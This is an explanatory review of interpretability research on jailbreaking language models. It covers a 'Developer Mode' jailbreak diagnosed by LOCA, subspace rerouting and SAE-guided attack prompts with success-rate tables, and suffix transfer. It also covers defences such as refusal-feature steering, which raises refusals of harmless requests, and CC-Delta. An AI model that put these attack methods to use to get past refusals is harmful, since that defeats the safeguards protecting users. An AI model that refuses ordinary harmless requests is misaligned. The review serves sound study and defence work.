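One of the jailbreaks told Llama that it was running in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless programming requests. The prompt had apparently hidden the danger and made the request look like a coding question. Restoring the refusal in an early layer took five changes, and Kumar and Ahuja could not explain the last one, which strengthened a feature for harmless questions.

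In LOCA's main tests, a refusal counts as restored when the answer's first token matches that of the original refusal, which is only a proxy for refusing. A change that restores refusal also doesn't necessarily reverse what the jailbreak did. Still, the results suggest that prompts can defeat refusal through several different features. LOCA diagnoses existing jailbreaks and does not write new ones.

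### Turning steering into a prompt

Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, wrote new attack prompts. Their method, subspace rerouting, chooses extra tokens that move the model's activations on a harmful request into the region where activations on harmless requests normally lie. One version defines the region with linear classifiers trained on activations, and another uses the refusal direction. The table compares the success rates of both versions, in per cent, with those of nanoGCG, an improved version of GCG.

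| Model | No attack | nanoGCG | Rerouting, classifiers | Rerouting, refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 6 | 88 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 53 | 84 | 54 |

A third version, which draws attention away from the harmful words, reached only 14–34% on the Llama and Gemma models, even with several attempts.

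The classifier version was also much faster, taking 0.1 to 4 minutes per jailbreak after about 15 minutes of training the classifiers. The paper lists 2,181 to 5,610 minutes for nanoGCG on the three models nanoGCG could break, but these numbers are probably seconds. They would then equal about 36, 94 and 56 minutes, close to the 35, 94 and 54 minutes the paper gives elsewhere for a single attempt. Allowing for failed attempts, nanoGCG would need about 43 minutes per jailbreak on Qwen, 4.5 hours on Gemma and 30 hours on Llama 3.2 1B. The speedup is smallest on Gemma, where rerouting is still nearly 70 times faster.

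Winninger and colleagues also compared the prompts with steering on Llama 3.2 1B. Between the steered layers, the activations drifted back towards refusal under steering but stayed on the harmless side with the added text. This shows that ordinary tokens can have much the same effect on activations as a direct edit. It doesn't show which is more powerful, because the test gave the text a stronger target than the steering, a choice the blog post *Subspace Rerouting* calls "slight cheating".

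Moving the activations did not guarantee a useful answer. Llama responded to nearly all the requests about bombs with recipes for cakes, which it described as having an explosion of flavours. In one run, 92 of 160 candidate suffixes worked, but the suffix that best met the method's objective failed.

The prompts did badly on models other than the ones they were designed on. Winninger and colleagues tested all 12 pairings of a source model with a different target model, and in six of them no prompt worked. The highest success rate was 33%, for prompts designed on Llama 3.2 1B and tried on Qwen. But Qwen answered 12% of requests without any attack, and according to the blog post, almost any added text seems to break it. Between the two Llama models, 16% of prompts designed on the smaller model worked on the larger, and none worked in the other direction.

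Winninger and colleagues call these rates "extremely poor" and attribute them to the attack's precision. That is plausible, because the search fits the text to a boundary in one model's activations, and another model may place the same text on the other side of its own boundary. According to *Subspace Rerouting*, limited hardware restricted the project to models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the approach may not work on larger ones.

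### Prompts designed with SAE features

*Subspace Rerouting* also reports an attempt to use SAEs for jailbreaks, which stalled because the author could not find features that steered the model towards compliance. Shu, Li and colleagues (2025) got further in *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation*, by rewriting harmful prompts to strengthen the SAE features most active in known attack prompts. They trained their SAEs on Llama 2 7B and tested the rewritten prompts on Qwen3-32B, so the attack never used the target's internals.

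They also combined the rewriting with two attacks that don't need interpretability. DRA disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it, while the "Adaptive" attack adjusts its prompts to the target's responses. Success rates on Qwen3-32B are in per cent.

| Starting prompt | Without SAE rewriting | With SAE rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10 | 29 |
| DRA | 73 | 79 |
| Adaptive | 77 | 95 |

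This is better evidence of transfer than the rerouting results because the prompts transferred to a larger model from a different family. The SAE method alone was far weaker than either existing attack, so its strongest result is the rise from 77% to 95%.

That rise may not come from the features. Shu and colleagues report no control with randomly reworded prompts, and the random-steering experiments by Korznikov and colleagues show why one is necessary. Shu and colleagues also tried several layers and chose the best one on the same data they used to calculate the 29%.

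The DRA result is also odd. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave each answer a safety score from 0 to 1, and any answer below 0.7 counted as a successful attack. Rewriting the DRA prompts produced more successful attacks, but it also raised the average safety score from 0.31 to 0.46.

### What makes a suffix transfer

If interpretability could identify which suffixes will transfer, an attacker could select for them. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They measured how far each suffix pushed a request away from refusal:

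$$\text{push} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{request}} \cdot \mathbf{r} \;-\; \mathbf{a}_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot \mathbf{r}.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation at the end of the instruction, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the refusal direction. If the first product is 5 and the second is 2, the push is 3.

In three of the four models, the push was the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on a new request. With the other measures at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5 3B and by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B. How similar the old and new requests were in meaning mattered little.

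Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only with this Qwen and this Llama. Suffixes made on Llama worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and those with a larger push again tended to succeed more often. So few suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama that no measure predicted which ones would.

The researchers then rewarded the push while searching for new suffixes on Llama. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six reward strengths and fell below its starting value at the two highest. Rewarding movement in other directions raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, based on only 2,000 tests per setting. These small gains were measured on the model used to make the suffixes, so they don't show that the reward improves transfer to another model. An attacker also can't measure the push inside a closed model, so they would have to hope that a large push in the open model carries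 over.

### The comparison that matters for closed models

Subspace rerouting is much faster than nanoGCG, but both need the model's weights, so an attacker cannot run either directly on a closed model. The relevant alternatives are attacks that use the target's responses, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on those responses. In the HarmBench results that Arditi and colleagues reproduce, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 58% of those to Qwen 7B, while GCG, which uses the weights, succeeded on 34.5% and 79.5%. Those models are too old for the figures to indicate how a current closed model would perform, but PAIR has the advantage of running on the target itself, so it does not depend on prompts transferring from another model.

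Fine-tuning can also help an attacker who has no access to the target's weights. Winninger and colleagues mention AdvPrompter, an attack that fine-tunes a separate language model to write adversarial suffixes for the target. Interpretability would have to improve on this approach too to offer attackers more than fine-tuning does.

To show an advantage, researchers would have to design prompts from an open model's internals and test them on a closed model with its usual filters in place. They would need to compare them with prompts made by ordinary optimisation on the same open model, since some of those may transfer too. They would also need to run an attack like PAIR directly on the closed model, with the same number of queries and a similar computing budget. They would have to test every method on new requests, and the judges would have to check whether the answers were correct and useful.

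None of these studies makes that comparison. Winninger and colleagues, Shu and colleagues, and Ball and colleagues all attacked open models, and Arditi and colleagues call transfer from open models to closed ones unclear. The closest attempt that Winninger and colleagues cite is xJailbreak (Lee and colleagues, 2025), which uses an open model's activations to guide a search for prompts against a model whose internals are hidden. Winninger and colleagues do not report how well it works.

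## Superposition and adversarial examples

Gradient searches such as GCG find inputs that make a model misbehave, but they don't explain why such inputs exist or why some also work on a second model. Researchers faced this puzzle before chat models existed, because image classifiers mislabel photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. They call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

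One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a model stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap. Superposition also makes models hard to interpret, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. If it also makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples, an attacker might be able to find their weak points using a dictionary of features, such as the one an SAE provides.

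### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores five features. Their directions $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_5$ have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When the features have the values $x_1, \dots, x_5$, the activation is $\mathbf{h} = \sum_i x_i \mathbf{w}_i$. The next layer can read feature 1 linearly by computing

$$\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{h} = x_1 + 0.31\,(x_2 + x_5) - 0.81\,(x_3 + x_4).$$

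The coefficients are the cosines of 72° and 144°, the angles between feature 1 and the others. If every feature had its own dimension, the readout would be $x_1$.

An attacker who changes the inputs by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ changes this readout by $\sum_i (\mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{w}_i)\,\delta_i$. For a change of length 1, the sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ is proportional to feature $i$'s overlap with feature 1.

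| Feature | Overlap with feature 1 | Most effective change of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 and 5 (each) | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 4 (each) | −0.81 | −0.51 |

The readout then moves by

$$\sqrt{1 + 2\cos^2 72^\circ + 2\cos^2 144^\circ} = \sqrt{5/2} \approx 1.58,$$

compared with at most 1 if every feature had its own dimension. Even an attacker who leaves feature 1 alone and changes only the other four can move its readout by $\sqrt{3/2} \approx 1.22$. That is more than the attacker would achieve by spending the whole change on feature 1. For $n$ features spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the largest response is $\sqrt{n/m}$, so its square equals the number of features per dimension.

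Networks usually add a bias $b$ to a readout and pass the result through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This filters out some of the interference. If only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the two false signals of 0.31 but also lowers the true signal to 0.69. The network can compensate with longer directions. If they are about 1.2 times as long and the bias is about −0.45, the readouts become 1 and four zeros.

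This filter works when one feature is active at a time, but an attacker can activate several. Features 2 and 5 together add 0.90 to the readout of feature 1, and the bias cancels only half of that, so the readout is 0.45 although feature 1 is absent. Because the directions are longer, an input change of length 1 can move a readout that is already above zero by about 2.29, more than before the filter was added. But if every feature is at zero, a change shorter than about 0.2 has no effect.

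### Evidence from toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features and then reconstruct them. When five features of unequal importance were always active, a network with two dimensions gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Overlap causes little error when features are sparse, because they rarely interfere with one another. An attacker can cause interference by activating combinations of features that almost never occur in the training data.

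To measure vulnerability, Elhage and colleagues changed each input by up to a tenth of the average input length. An ordinary gradient search worked poorly on the sparsest data because the ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time, leaving no gradient to follow, so they calculated the best attack on each feature directly and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, closely following the number of features per dimension. The pentagon calculation suggests the same pattern, since these networks minimise a squared error and the squared response equals the number of features per dimension.

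More training data would not remove this weakness, because superposition remains the best way to represent sparse features even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the inputs.

"Toy Models of Superposition" does not estimate how much of the vulnerability of real models comes from superposition, and it notes that other theories explain adversarial examples without it. It also lists what would follow if superposition were a major cause. Robust models would perform worse because they would have to give up features, and they might be easier to interpret. Adversarial examples might also transfer between models, if similar data led the models to arrange their features similarly. Earlier work had already reported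 all of these patterns, so they support the superposition account less than a successful new prediction would.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for cause and effect in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how sparse the features were. Sparser features produced more superposition and made the networks more vulnerable to a gradient attack. Varying the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which could affect the result. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because fewer active features leave the attacker fewer open paths through the ReLUs.

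They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

The number of features per dimension did not fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. Opposite pairs may be safer because their interference is always negative, so a ReLU can remove it without a bias or longer directions.

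### The indirect evidence from ResNet18

With real image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis could only test whether making a classifier more robust reduces superposition, because nobody knows the classifier's true features and they had no way to change its superposition directly. They used versions of ResNet18, a common classifier, that earlier researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs to withstand attacks of different strengths. They trained SAEs on each version's activations and used the SAE's reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active SAE features, the more robust classifiers had lower reconstruction errors.

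Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of anything besides reduced superposition that would lower the SAE's reconstruction error. But the error might also be lower because a robust classifier represents less detail. If one 500-dimensional layer stores 400 features and another stores 200, neither needs to overlap them, but an SAE with few active features will probably reconstruct the second layer better. The result is consistent with reduced superposition but doesn't establish it.

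Adversarial images also activated more SAE features than clean ones. At the last stage of the classifier, a clean image activated 126 features on average, and an image altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker single-step attack raised the number only to 128. At earlier stages, the strong attack increased the number by 12% to 39%. This is consistent with attacks working by activating many overlapping features. But adversarial images were compared only with clean ones, so a strong attack may activate more features for some other reason.

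### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026, first released in October 2025) tried to predict the attack itself. They built a synthetic task in which a network receives evidence for $k$ classes, compresses it into $m$ dimensions and outputs the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can be calculated with simple sums, so the researchers could check whether an altered input still belonged to its original class.

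For a linear network, the most effective small change for moving an input from class $a$ towards class $b$ is

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \propto W_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_b - \mathbf{w}_a),$$

where $W_e$ maps the inputs into the $m$ dimensions and $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{w}_b$ are the directions used to read out the two classes. Suppose the directions for classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network uses the same directions to store the evidence as to read it out. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 alone, because (0.71, 0.71) · (−1, 1) = 0. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the product is −1.41, and the best attack reduces the evidence for class 3 more than it changes the evidence for either of the other classes. The two networks are equally compressed but have different weak points.

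Changes found by gradient search matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. That match is weak evidence about superposition, because the formula describes the gradient of any linear network, with or without overlap. Varying the overlap gave stronger evidence. When each class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempts changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of inputs that networks still classified correctly under attack as the researchers added classes.

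| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but this cannot explain the whole decline. A network with ten classes in five dimensions was right 87.2% of the time, while one with only eight classes in two dimensions was right 11.1% of the time.

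The synthetic task also shows when attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, the networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked the features in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the features in a fixed order, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

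The researchers then trained vision transformers on four sets of small photographs, compressing the activations just before the final classification. For each class other than the original and the wrong answer, they compared how much an attack pushed that class with how much the class's direction overlapped with the attack's. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the final layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. One attack that made the model mistake a truck for a car also made "horse" less likely and "ship" more likely, as the overlaps predicted.

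These collateral effects show how an attack spreads, but they may not explain why the classifier is vulnerable. Another test on CIFAR-10 suggests that overlap in the final layer is not the main cause of the vulnerability. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean images | Images with ordinary blur and noise | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
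| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability is not simply a loss of capacity, since accuracy under attack did not fall along with accuracy on clean or blurred images. But giving each class its own dimension hardly helped. Of the images each model had classified correctly, the most compressed model still got about 20% right under attack, compared with about 15% for the least compressed one. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

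### Robust models with more features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that whether making a model robust reduces superposition depends on the model and the task. If superposition caused most adversarial vulnerability, a reduction would be expected in most cases.

They estimate how many features a layer uses from the activity of an SAE. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity over many inputs, the effective number of features is

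$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Four features with equal shares of the activity give $F$ = 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, $F$ falls to about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In a layer with two neurons, the two cases score 2 and 1.3. On toy models, whose true superposition is known, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

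Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained several kinds of image classifier. The effective number of features rose on tasks with two classes, in some cases doubling, but typically fell on tasks with ten, by up to 60%. Networks with a single layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. The team concludes that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, whereas one without spare capacity has to lose some features.

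Their results for ResNet-18 appear to conflict with those of Gorton and Lewis. On CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the later ones. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in robust versions of the same architecture. But they used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and leaves the network less spare capacity, so the two results may be compatible. The teams also used different measures, and an SAE's reconstruction error can fall while activity spreads over more features.

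*Superposition as Lossy Compression* says in its abstract that its results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but they leave open whether overlap between features makes a model easier to attack, because $F$ depends on how evenly activity is spread over the features, not on the angles between them. A robust network might store more features but arrange them so that they interfere less harmfully. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how superposition and robustness affect each other, and they suggest experiments that would constrain superposition directly.

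### Features that are fragile in themselves

Ilyas and colleagues gave the best-known rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that help to predict the right answer but that a small change can erase or reverse. For example, a classifier rewarded only for accuracy will use a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, though a person might not notice it. If they are right, even a classifier with a separate dimension for every feature, and so no overlap, would be vulnerable.

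Their most striking experiment, as Gorton and Lewis summarise it, involved training a model on wrong labels. Suppose an attacker alters photographs of dogs until one classifier labels them as cats, and a researcher then trains a new model on the altered photographs with the label "cat". To a person, every training example looks like a mislabelled dog, but the new model still learns to classify ordinary photographs correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained information that helps to identify real cats.

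Gorton and Lewis believe superposition can explain this too, because an attack activates combinations of useful features that overlap with its target. But the new model could learn from such an attack only if its features overlapped in much the same way as the first model's. The transfer experiments on the synthetic task show that this can happen when the data are strongly correlated. The account of Ilyas and colleagues explains the wrong-label result more directly, without assuming anything about how either model arranges its features.

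The two explanations could both be correct, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, preprint, August 2026) tries to combine them. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a model abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. The paper tests this on toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong, and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network kept all 70.

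The exact match is less surprising than it looks, because the weak features were much smaller than the attack. When features are zero 90% of the time, about three of the strong ones are active at once, each with a value near 5.7. The input then has a length of roughly 10 and the attack a tenth of that, about 1, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2. Representing the weak features helps the network very little and lets the attack distort its output, so dropping them is the obvious solution.

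Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as also helping to predict a label, but this network had no labels. Elimadi acknowledges that the experiment only approximates the original idea. He also chose the sparsity levels from a range in which adversarial training was already known to make networks drop more features. His proposal is plausible but needs testing on real models, including wide networks like those in which Bereska and colleagues saw the number of features rise.

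### What follows for language models and attackers

None of these five studies attacked a language model. Bereska and colleagues measured superposition in the small language model Pythia-70M but did not test the model's robustness. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B must choose among more than 128,000 tokens using activations with 4,096 dimensions. That is about 31 tokens per dimension, so overlap is unavoidable. They leave open whether this overlap determines which attacks succeed on large models.

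An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly but has to replace whole tokens in text, so an attack on a prompt is seldom a small change to the input. The GCG suffixes that succeeded against Gemma 2 worked largely by drawing attention away from the request, which is not obviously a case of many small overlaps adding up. The superposition account applies more naturally to small changes in the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but making those changes requires access to the vectors.

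An attacker who has that access and a feature dictionary can calculate which features overlap with refusal, but the calculation is of little use for steering. In the pentagon, an input change of length 1 can move a readout by 1.58 because it can change the activation by more than 1. If the attacker edits the activation directly, a change of length 1 can move the readout by at most 1, and it does so when it points along the feature itself, however many other features overlap with that feature.

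The overlaps could still help predict the side effects of steering. Steering along feature 1 in the pentagon by 1 raises the readouts of its two neighbours by 0.31 and lowers those of the other two features by 0.81. But such overlaps do not seem to explain why steering along SAE features on unrelated subjects weakens refusal, because the most harmful features that Korznikov and colleagues tested were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. Steering along one of them by three-quarters of the activation's length would typically change the activation's component along the refusal direction by only about 2% of that length.

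For attacks through the input, the gradient already reflects every overlap between features. The search that Stevinson and colleagues used came close to the best possible attack without information about how the features were arranged. A dictionary might make such a search faster, as the classifiers in subspace rerouting did, but an attacker who can compute gradients doesn't need one to exploit superposition.

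An attacker targeting a closed model has to hope that the model's features overlap in the same way as an open model's. Similar training data might make this more likely, but it would also help an ordinary gradient attack on the open model transfer, so the dictionary would not necessarily give the attacker an advantage.

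## Interpretability as a defence, and the weaknesses of its tools

A developer who hosts a model can read and edit its activations during every conversation, while customers see only text. The developer can strengthen the same refusal features that an attacker would suppress, and can check the activations for signs of a jailbreak that a prompt's wording conceals. But the developer can also fine-tune the model, write a stricter system prompt or add a filter, so a defence based on interpretability has to be compared with these alternatives, just as an attack based on interpretability has to be compared with fine-tuning.

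### Turning up one refusal feature

A team from Microsoft and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried the simplest version of this defence in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2025. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model. To find a refusal feature, the team sent the model one harmful request and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. The team then clamped candidates to a high value on 250 other prompts and kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

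The table compares this feature at two strengths with a system prompt instructing the model to consider safety first. The requests come from a public test set that accompanies the WildGuard classifier. Crescendo is a jailbreak spread over several turns of conversation. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | No defence | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
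| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Success rate of Crescendo | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 67.2 |

Steering made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Without steering, the refusal rate was 52 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This gap was 50 points with the feature set to 10 and 28 points with it set to 12, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The safety prompt stopped the Crescendo attack more often than either strength of steering and barely reduced accuracy. It did worse on XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words (how to "kill" a computer process, for example). The model refused 55% of these harmless questions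 with the prompt and 36% or 46% with steering, depending on its strength.

The steered model scored lower because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer. The team found no refusals in the ability tests. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than the others. When the team turned up a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, scores sometimes fell even more, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value on every token, whatever the feature represents.

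A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 60% to 80%, and the GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 60.65%. The table of Llama results also shows refusals of harmless XSTest questions rising from 8% to 60.65%. This is the same figure as the GSM8K score, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

The team suggests steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would leave most ordinary conversations unaffected. Someone could also use steering to amplify harmful features, but they would need the model's weights, and the team argues that such misuse adds no threat beyond fine-tuning.

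### Choosing features by what a jailbreak changes

A single feature, found in one refusal, may just be a poor choice. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, select tens or hundreds of features by measuring what jailbreaks do to them. Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact and wrap other text around it, such as a role-play. The method, CC-Delta, runs the model on the request alone and again on the wrapped version, and looks only at the request's own tokens both times. It averages the SAE codes over those tokens and subtracts:

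$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar{\mathbf{f}}_i^{\,\text{alone}} - \bar{\mathbf{f}}_i^{\,\text{wrapped}}\big).$$

For example, if feature A averages 4 when the request stands alone and 1 inside the role-play, while feature B averages 2 in both, then $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is 3 for A and 0 for B. A statistical test discards features whose change is inconsistent across the $N$ pairs, and a ranking picks the set $S$ of features to use. The defence then adds $\alpha\Delta_i$ to each chosen entry of the code. Because the decoder just adds up directions, this is the same as

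$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\sum_{i \in S}\Delta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. The developer needs the SAE to find the vector but not to apply it. This matters in practice, because running the SAE on each token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the vector.

Assogba and colleagues learned the vectors from five wrapping jailbreaks and tested them on twelve jailbreaks, seven of them new. Their safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, so higher is safer. They measured ability as the average of MMLU, fluency and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. For the two steering methods, the table shows the safest setting that lowered none of the three ability scores by more than ten points. Brackets show the change in average ability.

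| Model | No defence | Reminder in the prompt | CC-Delta | Steering without an SAE | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 (+0.6) | 63.3 (−3.4) | 60.4 (−3.7) | 91.3 (−8.7) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 (−0.2) | 70.5 (−3.9) | 70.1 (−3.7) | 99.3 (−23.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 (0.0) | 74.1 (−3.9) | 67.4 (0.0) | 99.8 (−48.3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 (+0.4) | 70.4 (−5.3) | 57.3 (−4.0) | 79.5 (−1.7) |

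Steering without an SAE adds the difference between average activations, which is calculated in much the same way as a refusal direction. CC-Delta was safer than this method on all four models, though by only 0.4 points on Gemma 2 9B. It also preserved knowledge much better than steering the single feature in Phi-3 Mini did, with MMLU falling by less than three points on every model. Its main drawback was that instruction-following scores fell by about seven to nine points.

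Other comparisons are less favourable to CC-Delta. On Llama, a prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly improved safety more than CC-Delta did, without reducing the model's ability. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to behave safely while an optimiser disturbs its activations, beat CC-Delta on both safety and ability on Qwen. It also made the other three models much safer than CC-Delta did, but it ruined Llama's fluency and greatly reduced Gemma 2 9B's ability. CC-Delta's main advantage over fine-tuning is that a developer can change its strength at any time without retraining.

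Assogba and colleagues also tested PAIR, which could rewrite each prompt up to twenty times. PAIR cut the undefended models' safety scores to between 17 and 22. With the ten-point limit on lost ability, CC-Delta raised them only to between 25 and 36. Allowing a loss of up to 25 points on each measure raised safety to between 63 and 68 on three models, but only to 34 on Gemma 2 9B.

OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies text separately from the model, did better than CC-Delta at the ten-point limit. When it screened the incoming prompts, safety under PAIR was between 36 and 39. The comparison favours the service because it assumes no loss of ability, ignoring any harmless requests the filter would block. CC-Delta can reach higher safety scores if the developer accepts a greater loss of ability, and a developer could use both.

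PAIR adapts to the answers it receives, but it has no information about the steering vector and cannot compute gradients through it. The experiments therefore don't show how well CC-Delta would withstand an attack designed specifically against it.

The chosen features were hard to interpret. The top-ranked one on Llama had a label about freedom of speech, which sounds relevant, but others in the top 25 had labels about musicians, drinks and Java classes. All 25 became weaker in the jailbreaks, and only six were active there. This suggests that these jailbreaks worked by suppressing features that the plain request activates. A developer can use that pattern without trusting the labels.

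### Passing the activations through an SAE

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted a published SAE into a middle layer and passed only its reconstruction to the later layers, without strengthening any feature. The toy SAE introduced at the start turns (3, 4.5) into (3.24, 4.32), and the difference between the two is lost. If an adversarial suffix depends on details the SAE fails to reproduce, it should stop working.

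They tested this on six models with GCG, the gradient search for adversarial suffixes, using about 218 requests from HarmBench. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, so GCG could compute its gradients through the SAE. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | No SAE, suffix made for it | SAE, no suffix | SAE, suffix made without it | SAE, suffix made against it |
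|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

On the two smaller Gemma models, suffixes made against the SAE succeeded three to four times as often as suffixes made without it. A developer who tested only old attacks would have badly overestimated the protection. An attacker will use whatever works best, so the fair figure for each defended model is the highest in the last three columns. By that measure, the SAE still cut attack success by 45% to 70%.

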